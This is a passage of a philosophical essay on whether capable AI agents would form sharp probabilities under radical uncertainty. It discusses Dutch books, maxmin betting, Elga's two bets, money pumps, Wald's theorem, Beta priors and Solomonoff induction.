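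Weiser and von Krogh, in *Artificial intelligence and radical uncertainty*, ask how AI can help people make decisions despite that uncertainty. They think it can scan the surroundings for issues that need attention, supply context for framing a problem, combine ideas into new options, model scenarios for comparing those options, and speed up experiments. None of this requires assigning probabilities to future outcomes. Kay himself accepts that models can illustrate scenarios and test how far a conclusion depends on its assumptions.

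If people accept this help, though, AI will write some of the narratives that Kay and King want them to rely on. The blog ayjay quotes a warning from Gary Saul Morson and Julio M. Ottino that AI produces "narrative compression". Given enough data, it can make the path that events took look like the only possible one. Human historians do this too, but AI can do it on request for any outcome.

### Data against theory

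Felin and Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that AI predicts from past data, while people form theories about causes and run experiments that create new data. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. When the Wright brothers began, nearly every attempt at powered flight had failed, and someone who went by that record would have given up. Felin and Holweg call this gap between belief and evidence a data-belief asymmetry, and think that new knowledge depends on it.

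In *Uncertain Terms* (White, 2025), an interview, the business scholar Amar Bhidé similarly says that a model with a billion variables still extrapolates from history, and that the future of a dynamic economy always differs from its past.

A Bayesian can explain the Wright brothers' experiments without any such asymmetry, because an agent that reasons from data can still have good reason to seek new data. Suppose an agent thinks a design has a 5 per cent chance of flying, a test costs $1,000, and success would be worth $100,000. The expected payoff is $5,000, which is more than the test costs, so the agent should run it even though it will probably fail.

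Felin also makes this argument with a thought experiment in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a debate published by Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026). He says that if a language model trained in 1633 on every scientific text written by then were asked about Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would repeat the orthodox view and call the claim delusional. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained new models only on text from before a cutoff date, such as 1913, and Felin welcomes these as a practical test of the idea.

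The thought experiment assumes a model that counts authors instead of weighing their arguments. The texts of 1633 included Copernicus and Kepler, so a model that could follow a mathematical argument would have had a good case for Galileo's view. Galileo also had a telescope, which a model with access only to texts lacks, but people could give an AI instruments.

In the same debate, Felipe Csaszar answers that people, too, learn only from past experience. Chess programs judge each position fairly roughly but search an enormous number of them, and Csaszar expects that a system that generates and tests millions of business ideas would similarly find some that people would miss. He cites a study in which experienced investors rated business plans from a language model above plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up accelerator. These ratings don't show that the plans would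 make money.

Csaszar thinks the main obstacle is a lack of clear feedback. A chess program can learn from whether it wins, loses or draws, but strategy has no such signal. He wants researchers to build one, for instance by testing how well AI predicts how share prices will react to company announcements.

Much of Felin and Holweg's description of AI, from early 2024, is out of date. They described models that took in about 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, worked largely with text and learned by predicting the next word. Leading models now accept hundreds of times as much text, along with images and sound. Developers also train them by rewarding successful solutions, so the models do more than imitate human writing. AI systems have proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which refutes the claim that they cannot produce new knowledge.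 They also design and run experiments in some fields, especially computing.

These advances came fastest where a person or program could check the answer. A mathematical conjecture, however hard, is a puzzle in Kay's sense. But whether a firm chose the right strategy may remain a mystery even after the firm has failed, and a more capable model does not by itself provide the missing feedback. Kay's doubts about large worlds have therefore held up better than Felin and Holweg's doubts about novelty.

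### Data that do not exist until people choose

The strongest argument against a calculable future doesn't depend on how advanced AI is. Townsend, Hunt and Rady quote it from the management scholars Sharon Alvarez and Jay Barney. Alvarez and Barney say that when entrepreneurs create an opportunity by their own actions, the information needed to turn uncertainty into risk "does not yet exist", so nobody can collect or analyse it. A superintelligence could read every document in the world and still find no record of how customers responded to a product they had never seen.

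Taken alone, this argument would also imply that next year's house fires are incalculable, since they have not happened yet either. But Knight's insurers could still put good probabilities on them. The argument therefore also needs the premise that nothing known now is a good enough guide to how people will choose when they meet something new.

Foss (2024), in *How Is Strategy Useful in a World of Knightian Uncertainty?*, argues that experiments can often turn uncertainty into risk. For example, a firm that wants to know how customers will react to a new price can try it in a few shops. But Foss thinks experiments fail when a decision allows only one trial and also changes the conditions in which the firm makes it.

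His example is Thomas Edison, who set out to replace gaslight in lower Manhattan with electric light. Edison could test filaments as often as he liked, but he could not launch the whole system a hundred times and count the successes. He also tried to influence the demand he would have needed to predict. He staged public demonstrations, ran the first wires through existing gas lines, and charged by a meter much like the gas company's, so that the new light would seem familiar.

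An AI that knew far more about people might try to get round the single trial by simulating the customers. If the simulation is accurate, it in effect supplies the missing data before anyone has chosen. The firm could check it against choices that people have already made, though this would leave some doubt about a product unlike any before it. Such accuracy is possible in principle only if people's reactions to something new follow, at least with stable probabilities, from facts about them now. Alvarez and Barney's argument assumes, without evidence, that they do not.

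A sufficiently capable AI could also shape demand, as Edison did, which would make its forecasts come true more often. This works best on customers who are not trying to outguess it. Against an equally capable rival that is also shaping demand, the AI would face the same problem as in the market with room for only one firm.

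## Would bad bets and lost opportunities push a capable agent to sharp probabilities?

Suppose two AI systems invest in new products using the same evidence. One always acts on a sharp credence that customers will buy. The other has a credal set, and sometimes its evidence favours neither investing nor holding back. If the second system kept missing profits the first one made, competition might drive it out, or its designers might give it sharp credences, whether or not the evidence justified any particular number. Several arguments in decision theory aim to show that an agent without sharp credences will miss out on gains in this way.

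### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets, like the one Ramsey described, that loses money whatever happens. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. It would pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains and $60 for another that pays $100 if it doesn't, spending $120 to get back $100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the basic argument from cases like this to the conclusion that credences should obey the laws of probability.

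The Dutch book argument assumes that an agent already has an exact credence in each statement, so it can't show that an agent needs one. An agent could instead use a set of probability functions that put the chance of rain anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and accept a deal only when none of them gives it an expected loss. It would then pay at most $30 for a ticket that returns $100 if it rains, and at most $30 for one that returns $100 if it doesn't, so the pair would cost at most $60 and return $100. The same rule protects the agent from a sure loss on any set of deals. If each deal has no expected loss under a given probability function, all of them together have none either. Bets that are certain to lose have an expected loss under every probability function, so the agent would never accept a set of deals that guarantees a loss.

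### Refusing a sure gain

An agent that can't be led into a sure loss may still miss a sure gain. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares makes this objection to the maxmin rule in *Knightian uncertainty*, using a coin that may be biased. The agent knows only that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. One ticket costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 on heads, and another costs the same and pays $1.10 on tails.

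The heads ticket does worst if the chance of heads is 0.4, when it loses 50 − 0.4 × 110 = 6 cents on average. The tails ticket does worst at 0.6, and also loses 6 cents on average. The maxmin agent therefore refuses each ticket on its own, but it will buy the pair, which costs $1 and always returns $1.10. No sharp credence fits this behaviour if the agent cares only about expected money, because the heads ticket is worth buying at any credence in heads above about 0.455 and the tails ticket at any credence in heads below about 0.545. A sharp agent would always want at least one of them.

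Refusing each ticket on its own is sometimes sensible for other reasons. If each ticket cost $1,000,000 and paid $2,000,001, Soares would refuse either one alone but buy the pair, because losing a million dollars would hurt him more than winning a million would help. A Bayesian would also refuse if the seller seemed to know which way the coin was biased. The maxmin rule differs from ordinary caution only when the stakes are small and the seller is honest.

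The rule leads to odder behaviour when the seller flips a separate, fair coin to decide which ticket to sell. Suppose the agent can agree in advance to buy whichever ticket comes up. If the biased coin's chance of heads is 0.4, the heads ticket loses 6 cents on average and the tails ticket gains 16, so the agreement gains 5 cents on average. The average gain is the same if the chance is 0.6, or anything in between, so the maxmin agent agrees. But if it sees the fair flip first, it is offered a single ticket whose worst case is an average loss, so it refuses.

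So the agent would pay nearly 5 cents to avoid seeing the flip, because its worst case changes. Before the flip, it has to judge both tickets by the same chance of heads, but afterwards it judges a heads ticket as if that chance were 0.4 and a tails ticket as if it were 0.6. A sharp agent never has this reason to avoid free information, because it uses the same credence before and after the flip.

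The maxmin agent can avoid the loss by committing to buy before it looks. But it won't act like a sharp agent in every situation. If it learns that the seller will only ever offer the heads ticket, its best plan under the maxmin rule is still to refuse.

Soares also imagines a tennis match that has already finished. An agent reasons that the probability that Anabel won must now be either 0 or 1, but does not know which. If its credal set contains just those two values, it will refuse a bet on either player, even at a billion to one, since the worst case is certain loss. A defender of the rule can reply that the set is badly chosen. An agent whose set runs from 0.01 to 0.99 would accept any odds better than 99 to 1. Even the original agent could choose the player by tossing a fair coin, which would give it an even chance of winning the bet whoever won the match, provided that it commits to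 the bet before the toss.

The rule also does not always produce the caution that attracts people to it, because it guards against the worst case when probabilities are unknown but not against bad luck when they are known. In another of Soares's examples, an agent faces one of two boxes without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B. In the first box, drawer A has a 99 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of winning $99,300, for an expected gain of $3, while drawer B pays $2. In the second box, drawer A is a similar gamble with an expected gain of $5, and drawer B pays $10. The lowest expected value is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B, so the maxmin agent opens drawer A and almost certainly loses $1,000.

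### Elga's two bets

The most discussed philosophical argument for sharp probabilities, in Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), applies to more than the maxmin rule. Elga opposes the view that even a perfectly rational agent may have imprecise credences. To present that view at its strongest, he imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, and faster computers or a better brain would not obviously help.

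He then asks how an agent with such credences should respond to two bets. Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The agent hears about both in advance, decides whether to accept A, and a moment later decides whether to accept B, without learning anything about the weather in between. Anyone who accepts both gains $5 whether or not it rains.

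A sharp agent accepts A if its credence in rain is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. An agent whose imprecise credence runs from 0.1 to 0.8 may refuse A and then refuse B under maximality, which forbids an option only if some alternative has higher expected value under every distribution in the credal set. Refusing both gives up a certain $5. Elga thinks this is plainly irrational, though he admits he has no further argument for it.

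He considers several repairs. The agent could bet by the midpoint of its interval, here 0.45, so a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would be worth exactly $45 to it. But if the evidence does not justify a credence of exactly 0.45, it is hard to see why it would justify a price of exactly $45. Alternatively, refusing A could narrow the agent's interval to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that it would then accept B. This would mean that people should become more confident of rain when they put on a rain poncho and less confident when they put on a suede jacket, though they have learned nothing about the weather.

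The agent could also refuse A and plan to accept B. Elga objects using the example of Sally, who cares only about money. If she has refused A, the plan requires her to accept B, but if she had only ever been offered B, she could refuse it. Her beliefs and the money at stake when she decides about B are the same in both cases, so he thinks reason can't require different choices. Some philosophers reply that people have reason to keep to their plans because doing so leaves them better off. Elga's objection is strongest against an agent that looks only at the consequences of its present choice. A designer who cared about total winnings could build an agent that remembered its plans and kept to them, and would have no reason to regret doing so.

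Two years later, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) withdrew part of the argument, conceding that the maxmin rule escapes his two bets. Sahlin and Weirich had made the same point independently in *Unsharp sharpness*. The agent reasons backwards from the second bet. If it accepts A, it will then want B as well, because holding A alone could have an expected loss of $5 and holding both always gains $5. If it refuses A, it will also refuse B, which could have an expected loss of $7.50. It therefore compares a certain $5 with nothing, and accepts A. Elga adds that the rule can still require an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, as in the case of the fair flip.

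The maxmin agent can secure the $5 only if it knows that B is coming. Otherwise it refuses A, then refuses B. A sharp agent judges both bets by the same probability, so it never refuses both, even if B is a surprise. But it may not get the $5 either. With a credence of 0.7 in rain, it takes only B and loses $10 if the day is dry.

### Money pumps

Maximality also gives an agent incomplete preferences, which means that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor values them equally. Suppose its credence in rain runs from 0.1 to 0.8, and a ticket pays $100 if it rains. The ticket's expected value runs from $10 to $80, so the agent has no preference between the ticket and either $40 or $41. But it prefers $41 to $40, so it can't value the ticket exactly as much as both. Wentworth and Lorell give an example with the same structure in *Why Not Subagents?*, using pizza. If someone prefers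 pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them, no numerical scale of value can represent their preferences.

A money pump exploits such gaps through a series of trades. The agent starts with $41, swaps it for the ticket, and then swaps the ticket for $40. Maximality allows both trades, but they leave the agent a dollar poorer, which it could have foreseen. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses arguments of this kind to defend completeness, the requirement that preferences have no gaps, along with other axioms of expected utility theory.

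But the agent is allowed, not required, to make these swaps, so it can protect itself by choosing between whole plans. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes one such rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. Taking the ticket and then selling it for $40 is worse than keeping the $41 under every distribution, so the agent rules out that plan. It may still keep the $41, or take the ticket and hold on to it. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it avoids sequences of actions that foreseeably leave it worse off, and sets out conditions under which an agent with incomplete preferences can be invulnerable.

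Such an agent has to remember its past. If it forgot that it once held $41, it would have no objection to selling the ticket for $40. Participants in a discussion of the essay *Winning isn't enough* agreed that an agent that recalculated its plan from scratch at every step would lose its protection against such losses. The agent must also rule out plans that looked worse from some fixed earlier point of view, which takes extra computation that a superintelligence could do more easily than a person.

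A comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule merely fills the gaps in the agent's preferences at the beginning. Once the agent has settled on a plan for every offer it might receive, it may behave much like an agent with complete preferences. This is a good objection as far as behaviour goes, but the agent's beliefs allowed several plans, and choosing one did not make those beliefs more exact.

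### Wald's theorem

A strategy is dominated if another does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, proved in the 1940s, shows roughly that, under some technical conditions, every undominated strategy maximises expected value for some prior, as a Bayesian would. Demski (2018), in *Complete Class*, treats the theorem as a consequentialist foundation for decision theory because it starts from how well strategies do rather than from rules about belief.

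The game in which a fair flip decides which ticket is for sale shows how the theorem works. Suppose, for simplicity, that the biased coin's chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6. The table gives the average profit, in cents, of an agent's four simple strategies.

| Strategy | If the chance of heads is 0.4 | If the chance of heads is 0.6 | Best if the credence in 0.6 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy whichever ticket comes up | 5 | 5 | between 3/11 and 8/11 |
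| Buy only a heads ticket | −3 | 8 | above 8/11 |
| Buy only a tails ticket | 8 | −3 | below 3/11 |
| Never buy | 0 | 0 | never |

Never buying is dominated and is not the best strategy for any prior. Each of the other three strategies is best for some prior, and the theorem gives no reason to choose one over another.

Practical arguments for sharp probabilities show that an agent wastes opportunities unless an observer could describe its behaviour with some prior. Clifton and DiGiovanni's main reply, in *Winning isn't enough* (2024), is that these arguments do not show that the agent should calculate with that prior, or that the prior matches its beliefs. An agent could use a credal set to rule out bad plans, choose one of the remaining plans because it keeps a promise, and still waste no opportunities.

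The theorem's requirements also depend on how many choices an agent treats as one decision. If the agent knows that it will only ever be offered a heads ticket, refusing is not dominated, because buying would lose 6 cents on average if the chance of heads is 0.4. Refusing a lone tails ticket is not dominated either. Refusing the heads ticket fits a credence below 3/11 that the chance of heads is 0.6, and refusing the tails ticket fits a credence above 8/11, so no single prior fits both. Isaac Levi saw nothing wrong with this, because he denied that an agent must use the same distribution in separate decisions. An agent that planned its whole life as one decision would have to behave as if it had a single prior about everything it might bet on.

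### Is every act already a bet?

Ramsey likened going to the station to betting that the train will run. Soares adds that nobody can decline such bets, because inaction is also a choice. In his view, "Knightian uncertainty" is only a label for the limits of reasoners who can't think of every hypothesis or work out an exact credence. He says they should widen their error bars, expect surprises, and then act on the best credence they can form. He thinks anyone who treats this uncertainty differently from any other is mistaking a fact about the reasoner for a fact about the world.

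If Soares is right, a superintelligence would have less Knightian uncertainty because it had fewer limits. But Levi objected to exact probabilities because evidence can be thin, and that objection would still apply. A superintelligence that had seen only the toothpaste and the jellyfish would be free of the limits Soares describes, but it would still need a reason to prefer a probability of 0.54 to one of 0.6.

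DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* that a forced choice does not reveal a credence. His example is whether a pause in AI development would make a catastrophe less likely. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, or it might help the least careful developers. Someone who finds no way to weigh these possibilities against each other may still have to decide whether to campaign for a pause, and can decide on other grounds, such as a duty not to cause harm.

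A small piece of new evidence shows the difference between this state of mind and an even split. Suppose nearly 34,000 people have signed an open letter in favour of a pause, and the number rises to 40,000. Someone whose credence was exactly 0.5, and who gave the signatures any weight, would now lean towards a pause. Someone whose credences ran from 0.3 to 0.7 would shift the whole range slightly and remain undecided.

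Soares imagines showing his winnings to an agent that played the same games by the maxmin rule, and asking why it isn't rich. DiGiovanni replies that claims about "better decisions" usually assume sharp beliefs, because the average result depends on which situations an agent will meet, which is part of what it doesn't know. This reply holds for a lone heads ticket, since buyers get richer only if such coins land heads more than about 45.5 per cent of the time, which is the point in dispute. It fails when an agent can commit to buying whichever ticket a fair flip selects. That agent gains 5 cents on average whatever the bias of the coin it is betting on, so refusing is worse on anybody's beliefs.

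### What selection, training and self-modification would favour

Rivals seeking guaranteed profits would eliminate agents that accept Dutch books or let others pump money out of them. They could not exploit an agent with a wide gap between its buying and selling prices this way, because it can decline to trade. That agent would grow more slowly than a sharp rival whose credences match how often things happen, but it might outlast a sharp rival that bet heavily on a bad prior. Which of them does better depends on how often agents in their environment are harmed by missed opportunities and how often by bad gambles.

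Training by reward could push harder towards sharp probabilities. Suppose developers train a system on thousands of biased coins whose chance of heads averages 0.55. A 50-cent ticket that pays 110 cents on heads then gains 10.5 cents on average, while the matching tails ticket loses half a cent. Training would teach the system to buy heads tickets and refuse tails tickets, as if it had a credence of 0.55 in heads. If it then met coins that averaged 0.45, the same habit would on average lose half a cent on each heads ticket it bought and miss a gain of 10.5 cents on each tails ticket it refused. The system's behaviour would be sharp, but the 0.55 would come from the coins its developers happened to use.

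With enough new coins, the system could learn the new average. Clifton and DiGiovanni point out that proofs that a learner will eventually do well usually assume it can keep trying and recover from its mistakes. Neither assumption holds for a one-time, irreversible decision, and an agent gets no prompt feedback on a forecast of interest rates in twenty years. Training could still make a system give exact numbers for such questions, but the rewards would not have tested those numbers.

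The maxmin agent that expects the fair flip would want to rewrite itself to commit to buying whichever ticket comes up. It would gain nothing by also adopting an exact credence in heads, since any credence between about 0.455 and 0.545 would lead to the same purchases. An agent that expected many offers it could not foresee would have a stronger reason to adopt a sharp credence. It would still have to decide which number to adopt, but a single number would be an easy way to keep its later choices consistent.

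### Acting on a number and having grounds for it

The practical arguments therefore support the claim that an agent wanting to waste nothing should act, across the choices it can coordinate, as if it had some sharp credence. Participants in the *Winning isn't enough* discussion disagreed about whether this tells us anything about the agent's beliefs. One argued that an agent that might have to bet on any question must fix its odds in advance, and that those odds must lie inside its credal set. DiGiovanni resisted treating the prior that describes an agent's behaviour as something it reasonably believes. Even if the betting argument succeeds, it shows only that this prior is one of those the evidence allows.

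Defenders of sharp probabilities can answer that imprecise credences are no better grounded. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, asks what evidence could justify an interval from 0.2 to 0.8 for the toothpaste and not one from 0.2 to 0.80001. She proposes that a reasoner with poor evidence should be uncertain about which credence it supports, and maintains that a precise credence is always permissible. DiGiovanni accepts that the ends of the interval are partly arbitrary, but thinks the interval is still less arbitrary than a single number. Carr's objection is serious for anyone who claims that evidence demands one exact credal set, but it does not show that the evidence supports one exact probability.

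Elga allows that several different sharp credences may be rational on the same evidence, and insists only that a rational agent's credence must be one of them. On his view, two superintelligences with different priors could therefore price the same bet differently without either being open to a Dutch book or a money pump.

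## Would enough evidence single out one probability?

If two superintelligences start from different priors but see the same data, their credences may move closer together. If enough data always led them to the same probability, it would matter less that evidence cannot determine a prior. A coin of unknown bias that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips illustrates when they would reach the same probability and when they would not.

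### Six hundred heads in a thousand flips

Statisticians often model beliefs about such a coin with Beta priors, a family of priors that differ in two settings. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, gives the credence that the next flip will land heads, after *h* heads in *n* flips, as

(γλ + h) / (λ + n).

Here γ is the agent's credence in heads before any flips, and λ is the number of flips that this initial credence counts for. An agent with γ = 0.5 and λ = 2 has a credence of 601/1,002, or about 0.600, after the thousand flips. An agent with γ = 0.1 and λ = 10 reaches 601/1,010, or about 0.595. Their credences began 0.4 apart and now differ by less than 0.005.

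The statistician Peter Walley used the same formula to build a credal set. His model allows any γ between 0 and 1 but caps λ at *s*. The agent's credence in heads ranges from h/(n + s) to (h + s)/(n + s). With s = 2, this interval covers everything between 0 and 1 before the first flip, but only 600/1,002 to 602/1,002 after the thousand flips. A ticket that pays $100 on heads is then worth between $59.88 and $60.08. More flips shrink the interval's width toward zero.

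This works because the agent treats the flips as alike, so their order doesn't matter. Knight's manufacturer, however, has no such series of factories to learn from. Also, no amount of data can separate two hypotheses that give the same probability to everything anyone will observe, because Bayes' rule leaves the agent's relative credences in them unchanged.

### Credal sets that never narrow

Someone who wants a credal set to assume as little as possible might object to the ceiling on λ. Without it, the set contains every Beta prior, including one with γ = 0.01 and λ = 1,000,000. After 600 heads in 1,000 flips, that prior gives heads a credence of 10,600/1,001,000, or about 0.011, while the prior with γ = 0.99 and the same λ still gives about 0.990. Ten billion flips would bring both close to the coin's true bias, but the set also contains priors with a λ of a quadrillion, which would barely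 change. Each prior would eventually converge on the bias, but after any number of flips the set as a whole would still cover nearly everything from 0 to 1, which philosophers call belief inertia.

Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* proves that excluding priors that start close to 0 or 1 does not guarantee that evidence will narrow the agent's credence. If the agent allows only values of γ, the prior probability of heads, between 0.4 and 0.6, its credence will still cover that whole range after any number of flips. Even if the coin landed heads 900 times in 1,000, some priors in the set would give a probability of about 0.41 for heads on the next flip.

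*Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard 2013) raises the same problem with an urn in which either all the marbles are green or only one in ten is. Suppose the agent has a set of priors that assign every probability between 0 and 1 to all the marbles being green. Each time the agent draws a green marble and puts it back, the odds that they are all green increase tenfold. But the set includes priors with arbitrarily low starting odds, so after four billion green marbles in a row, its probabilities still range from 0 to 1. Rinard thinks the agent should by then be fairly confident that every marble is green.

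She also objects to starting with total imprecision. An agent that knows nothing about the colours in one urn should be less confident of drawing green from it than from an urn where 999,999 marbles in a million are green. Every member of the agent's credal set must reflect this comparison, so none can give green from the unknown urn a probability above 0.999999. The agent's credence therefore can't cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

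The philosopher James Joyce, who defends credal sets, accepts belief inertia for the coin. He argues that someone who knows nothing about a coin also knows nothing about how flips should change their opinion of it. Vallinder replies that the problem would spread, because if an agent must include every prior compatible with having no evidence, nearly all its beliefs start out as imprecise as possible and many of them stay that way. A superintelligence that followed this policy would learn little from its data.

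A ceiling on λ avoids this, but the evidence does not determine where to put it. After a thousand flips, a ceiling of s = 2 gives an interval 0.002 wide, while s = 100 gives one 0.09 wide. Bradley thinks the choice can reflect how much risk of error an agent will accept in its beliefs. An agent with imprecise credences, like one with a sharp prior, must therefore add something to its evidence before it can learn. For coins, the effect of the chosen ceiling fades as the flips accumulate.

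### Solomonoff induction

Beta priors can learn how often a coin lands heads, but they would never notice if heads and tails simply alternated. In the 1960s, the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that could discover any pattern a computer program can produce. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains how it works. The agent encodes its observations as a string of 0s and 1s. It also picks a universal programming language, meaning one that can express any procedure a computer could carry out. The prior for a string *x* is

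M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over every program p whose output begins with x,

with length measured in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simpler explanations count for more. After seeing *x*, the agent's credence that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) / M(x).

Suppose only two programs print output starting with ten zeros. One is 10 bits long and prints zeros forever, and the other is 20 bits long and prints ten zeros and then ones. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight, so after ten zeros the agent gives another zero a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999. If a 1 appears instead, the agent rules out the shorter program and expects more ones. The real calculation sums over infinitely many programs.

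Programs can also describe random processes, such as a biased coin, by calculating the probability of each bit. Let μ be the true process behind the data, and K(μ) the length of the shortest program for it. At each step, we take the difference between the agent's probability that the next bit is 1 and the true one, and square it. Over an endless sequence, the expected total of these squared errors is at most

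K(μ) × ln 2 / 2,

where ln 2 is about 0.693, apart from a constant that does not depend on μ. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, state the result with twice this total, because they count the errors for 0 and for 1 separately.

The proof starts with the sum that defines M, which includes the shortest program for μ with a weight of 2^(−K(μ)). M(x) is therefore at least that weight times the probability μ gives to x. This means that the natural logarithm of the ratio between μ's probability and M's never exceeds K(μ) ln 2, however long the sequence grows. That logarithm is also the sum of one term for each prediction, and the expected value of each term is at least twice the expected squared error. The expected squared errors therefore have a finite total even over an endless sequence, so they must shrink towards zero.

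If the true process has a 1,000-bit program, the expected sum of the agent's squared errors is at most about 347. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to that sum, so the agent should expect its probabilities to be off by 0.1 or more on at most about 34,700 predictions, however many it makes.

This is the strongest form of the view that an unbounded reasoner would end up with sharp, correct probabilities. The agent learns from one record that can include events of every kind, so nobody has to sort events into classes of like cases, as Knight's insurers did. Its prior already includes every hypothesis that a program can express, which removes the need to propose any. The method assumes only that some program could calculate the probabilities the world follows.

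Even then, the bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. An agent could predict well for a century and make its worst errors when something new happened. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that any single forecast, such as one about interest rates in twenty years, will be accurate.

### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for "ten zeros, then ones", the program using that command could be the shorter of the two in the example, and the agent would expect a 1 after ten zeros. Neth compares this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds. Every emerald seen so far is green, but it is also "grue", meaning green if already observed and blue if not. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are grue", but only in a language with a basic word for green and not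 for grue.

Defenders of Solomonoff induction reply that the choice of programming language matters less as data accumulate. A program written in one language will run in another if a translator is placed in front of it, so K(μ) changes by at most the translator's length. A 10,000-bit translator would raise the limit on total error by about 3,470, which is small for a machine that makes trillions of predictions. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two agents who give zero probability to the same events are each certain that their credences will merge as they see more of the same evidence.

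The reply does not help with events that have never happened. Suppose two hypotheses fit all the data, one on which a pattern continues and one on which it breaks in 2040. If the program for the break is 10 bits longer than the program for the continuation, the break has a probability of 1/1,025. In a language where it is only 3 bits longer, the probability is 1/9. Nothing the agents observe before 2040 will bring these probabilities closer together, because both hypotheses predict the same observations until then.

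Choosing a language does not quite make the prior sharp either. Some programs print a few bits and then nothing more, so the probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 can add up to less than 1. If they are 0.3 and 0.5, for example, 0.2 is missing. One remedy is to scale both up until they add up to 1, and another is to treat the missing 0.2 as the chance that the sequence ends. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is equally natural to treat it as total ignorance. The agent then has a credal set in which the probability of a 1 runs from 0.5 to 0.7. If the true process never ends, this gap closes as the agent's predictions approach the true probabilities.

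### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. The computer would have to know which programs will eventually print the data, but no general method can tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far ever will. A superintelligence bound by physical law could only approximate the method, for example by running each program for a limited time.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that any predictor a computer can run will fail on some pattern that a computer can produce. For a given predictor, the pattern is a sequence of bits that starts with 0. Each later bit is 1 if the predictor gave 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. After the first bit, the predictor therefore never gives the actual bit a probability above one half.

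Each bit in the sequence is the one the predictor considers less likely, or 0 if there is a tie. A predictor using the Beta prior with γ = 0.5 and λ = 2 gives a 1 (heads) a probability of 1/3 after the opening 0, so the next bit is 1. The probability is then 2/4, so the next bit is 0, and then 2/5, so the next is 1. The sequence continues 010101 and so on. The squared error on every prediction after the first is at least 0.25, so the total grows without limit. A better predictor would notice the alternation, but the same steps would produce another sequence that defeats that predictor. Solomonoff's method would learn the alternating sequence, since the program that generates it consists of the Beta predictor's program and a few more lines.

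In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg (2018) considers whether Solomonoff's method could count as a learning machine in a weaker sense. A computer can calculate values that rise steadily towards M(x), although it cannot determine how close they are. But a prediction is a ratio of two values of M, which a computer cannot approach in the same way. Sterkenburg concludes that "Putnam's argument stands". Putnam thought scientists avoid the problem by testing whatever theories people propose, but Sterkenburg argues that any specific procedure for doing so has the same weakness.

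We have no reason to expect natural processes to produce the one sequence that defeats a particular predictor. A rival might produce it deliberately if it had a copy of the predictor and enough computing power to run it. So Putnam's argument matters most in practice where AI systems can study one another.

Any sharp prior that a computer can use gives zero probability to some sequence that a computer could produce, and two such priors may exclude different sequences. When they do, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not apply. The philosophers Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart have proved that at least one of two agents with these priors must then give some probability to their moving towards maximal disagreement as they see the same evidence. Neth concludes that defenders of Solomonoff induction face a dilemma. They answer the objection about language by saying that priors converge, and the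 objection about computability by saying that computers can approximate the method, but the approximations need not converge.

If *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) is right that today's language models approximate Solomonoff induction, two models with different training are not guaranteed to reach the same probabilities, however much text they both process.

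### What prior would an ideal agent have?

In an appendix to *Should you go with your best guess?*, Jesse Clifton considers whether an agent without these limits on computation would have a single warranted prior. Clifton imagines an agent that can instantly work out the consequences of any prior, and asks which principles would determine which prior it should start with.

One candidate is the principle of indifference, which gives equal credence to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen tested it with an example in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre and nothing else is known about their size. If the agent spreads its credence evenly over side lengths, the probability that a side is at most half a metre is 1/2. But a cube of that size has faces of at most a quarter of a square metre, so spreading credence evenly over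 face areas gives 1/4, and using volume gives 1/8. Length, area and volume all describe the same cubes, and the principle gives no reason to prefer one. Clifton adds that the agent can't average the answers with equal weights, because it could use any power of the side length and there are infinitely many.

Bradley shows that Walley's model avoids the problem, because its interval depends only on how many cubes the agent has seen and how many of them were small. If 600 cubes in 1,000 have sides of at most half a metre, the interval is 600/1,002 to 602/1,002 under every description. But the same thousand cubes also bring sharp agents close to agreement. With λ = 2, starting credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 become 601/1,002, 600.5/1,002 and 600.25/1,002.

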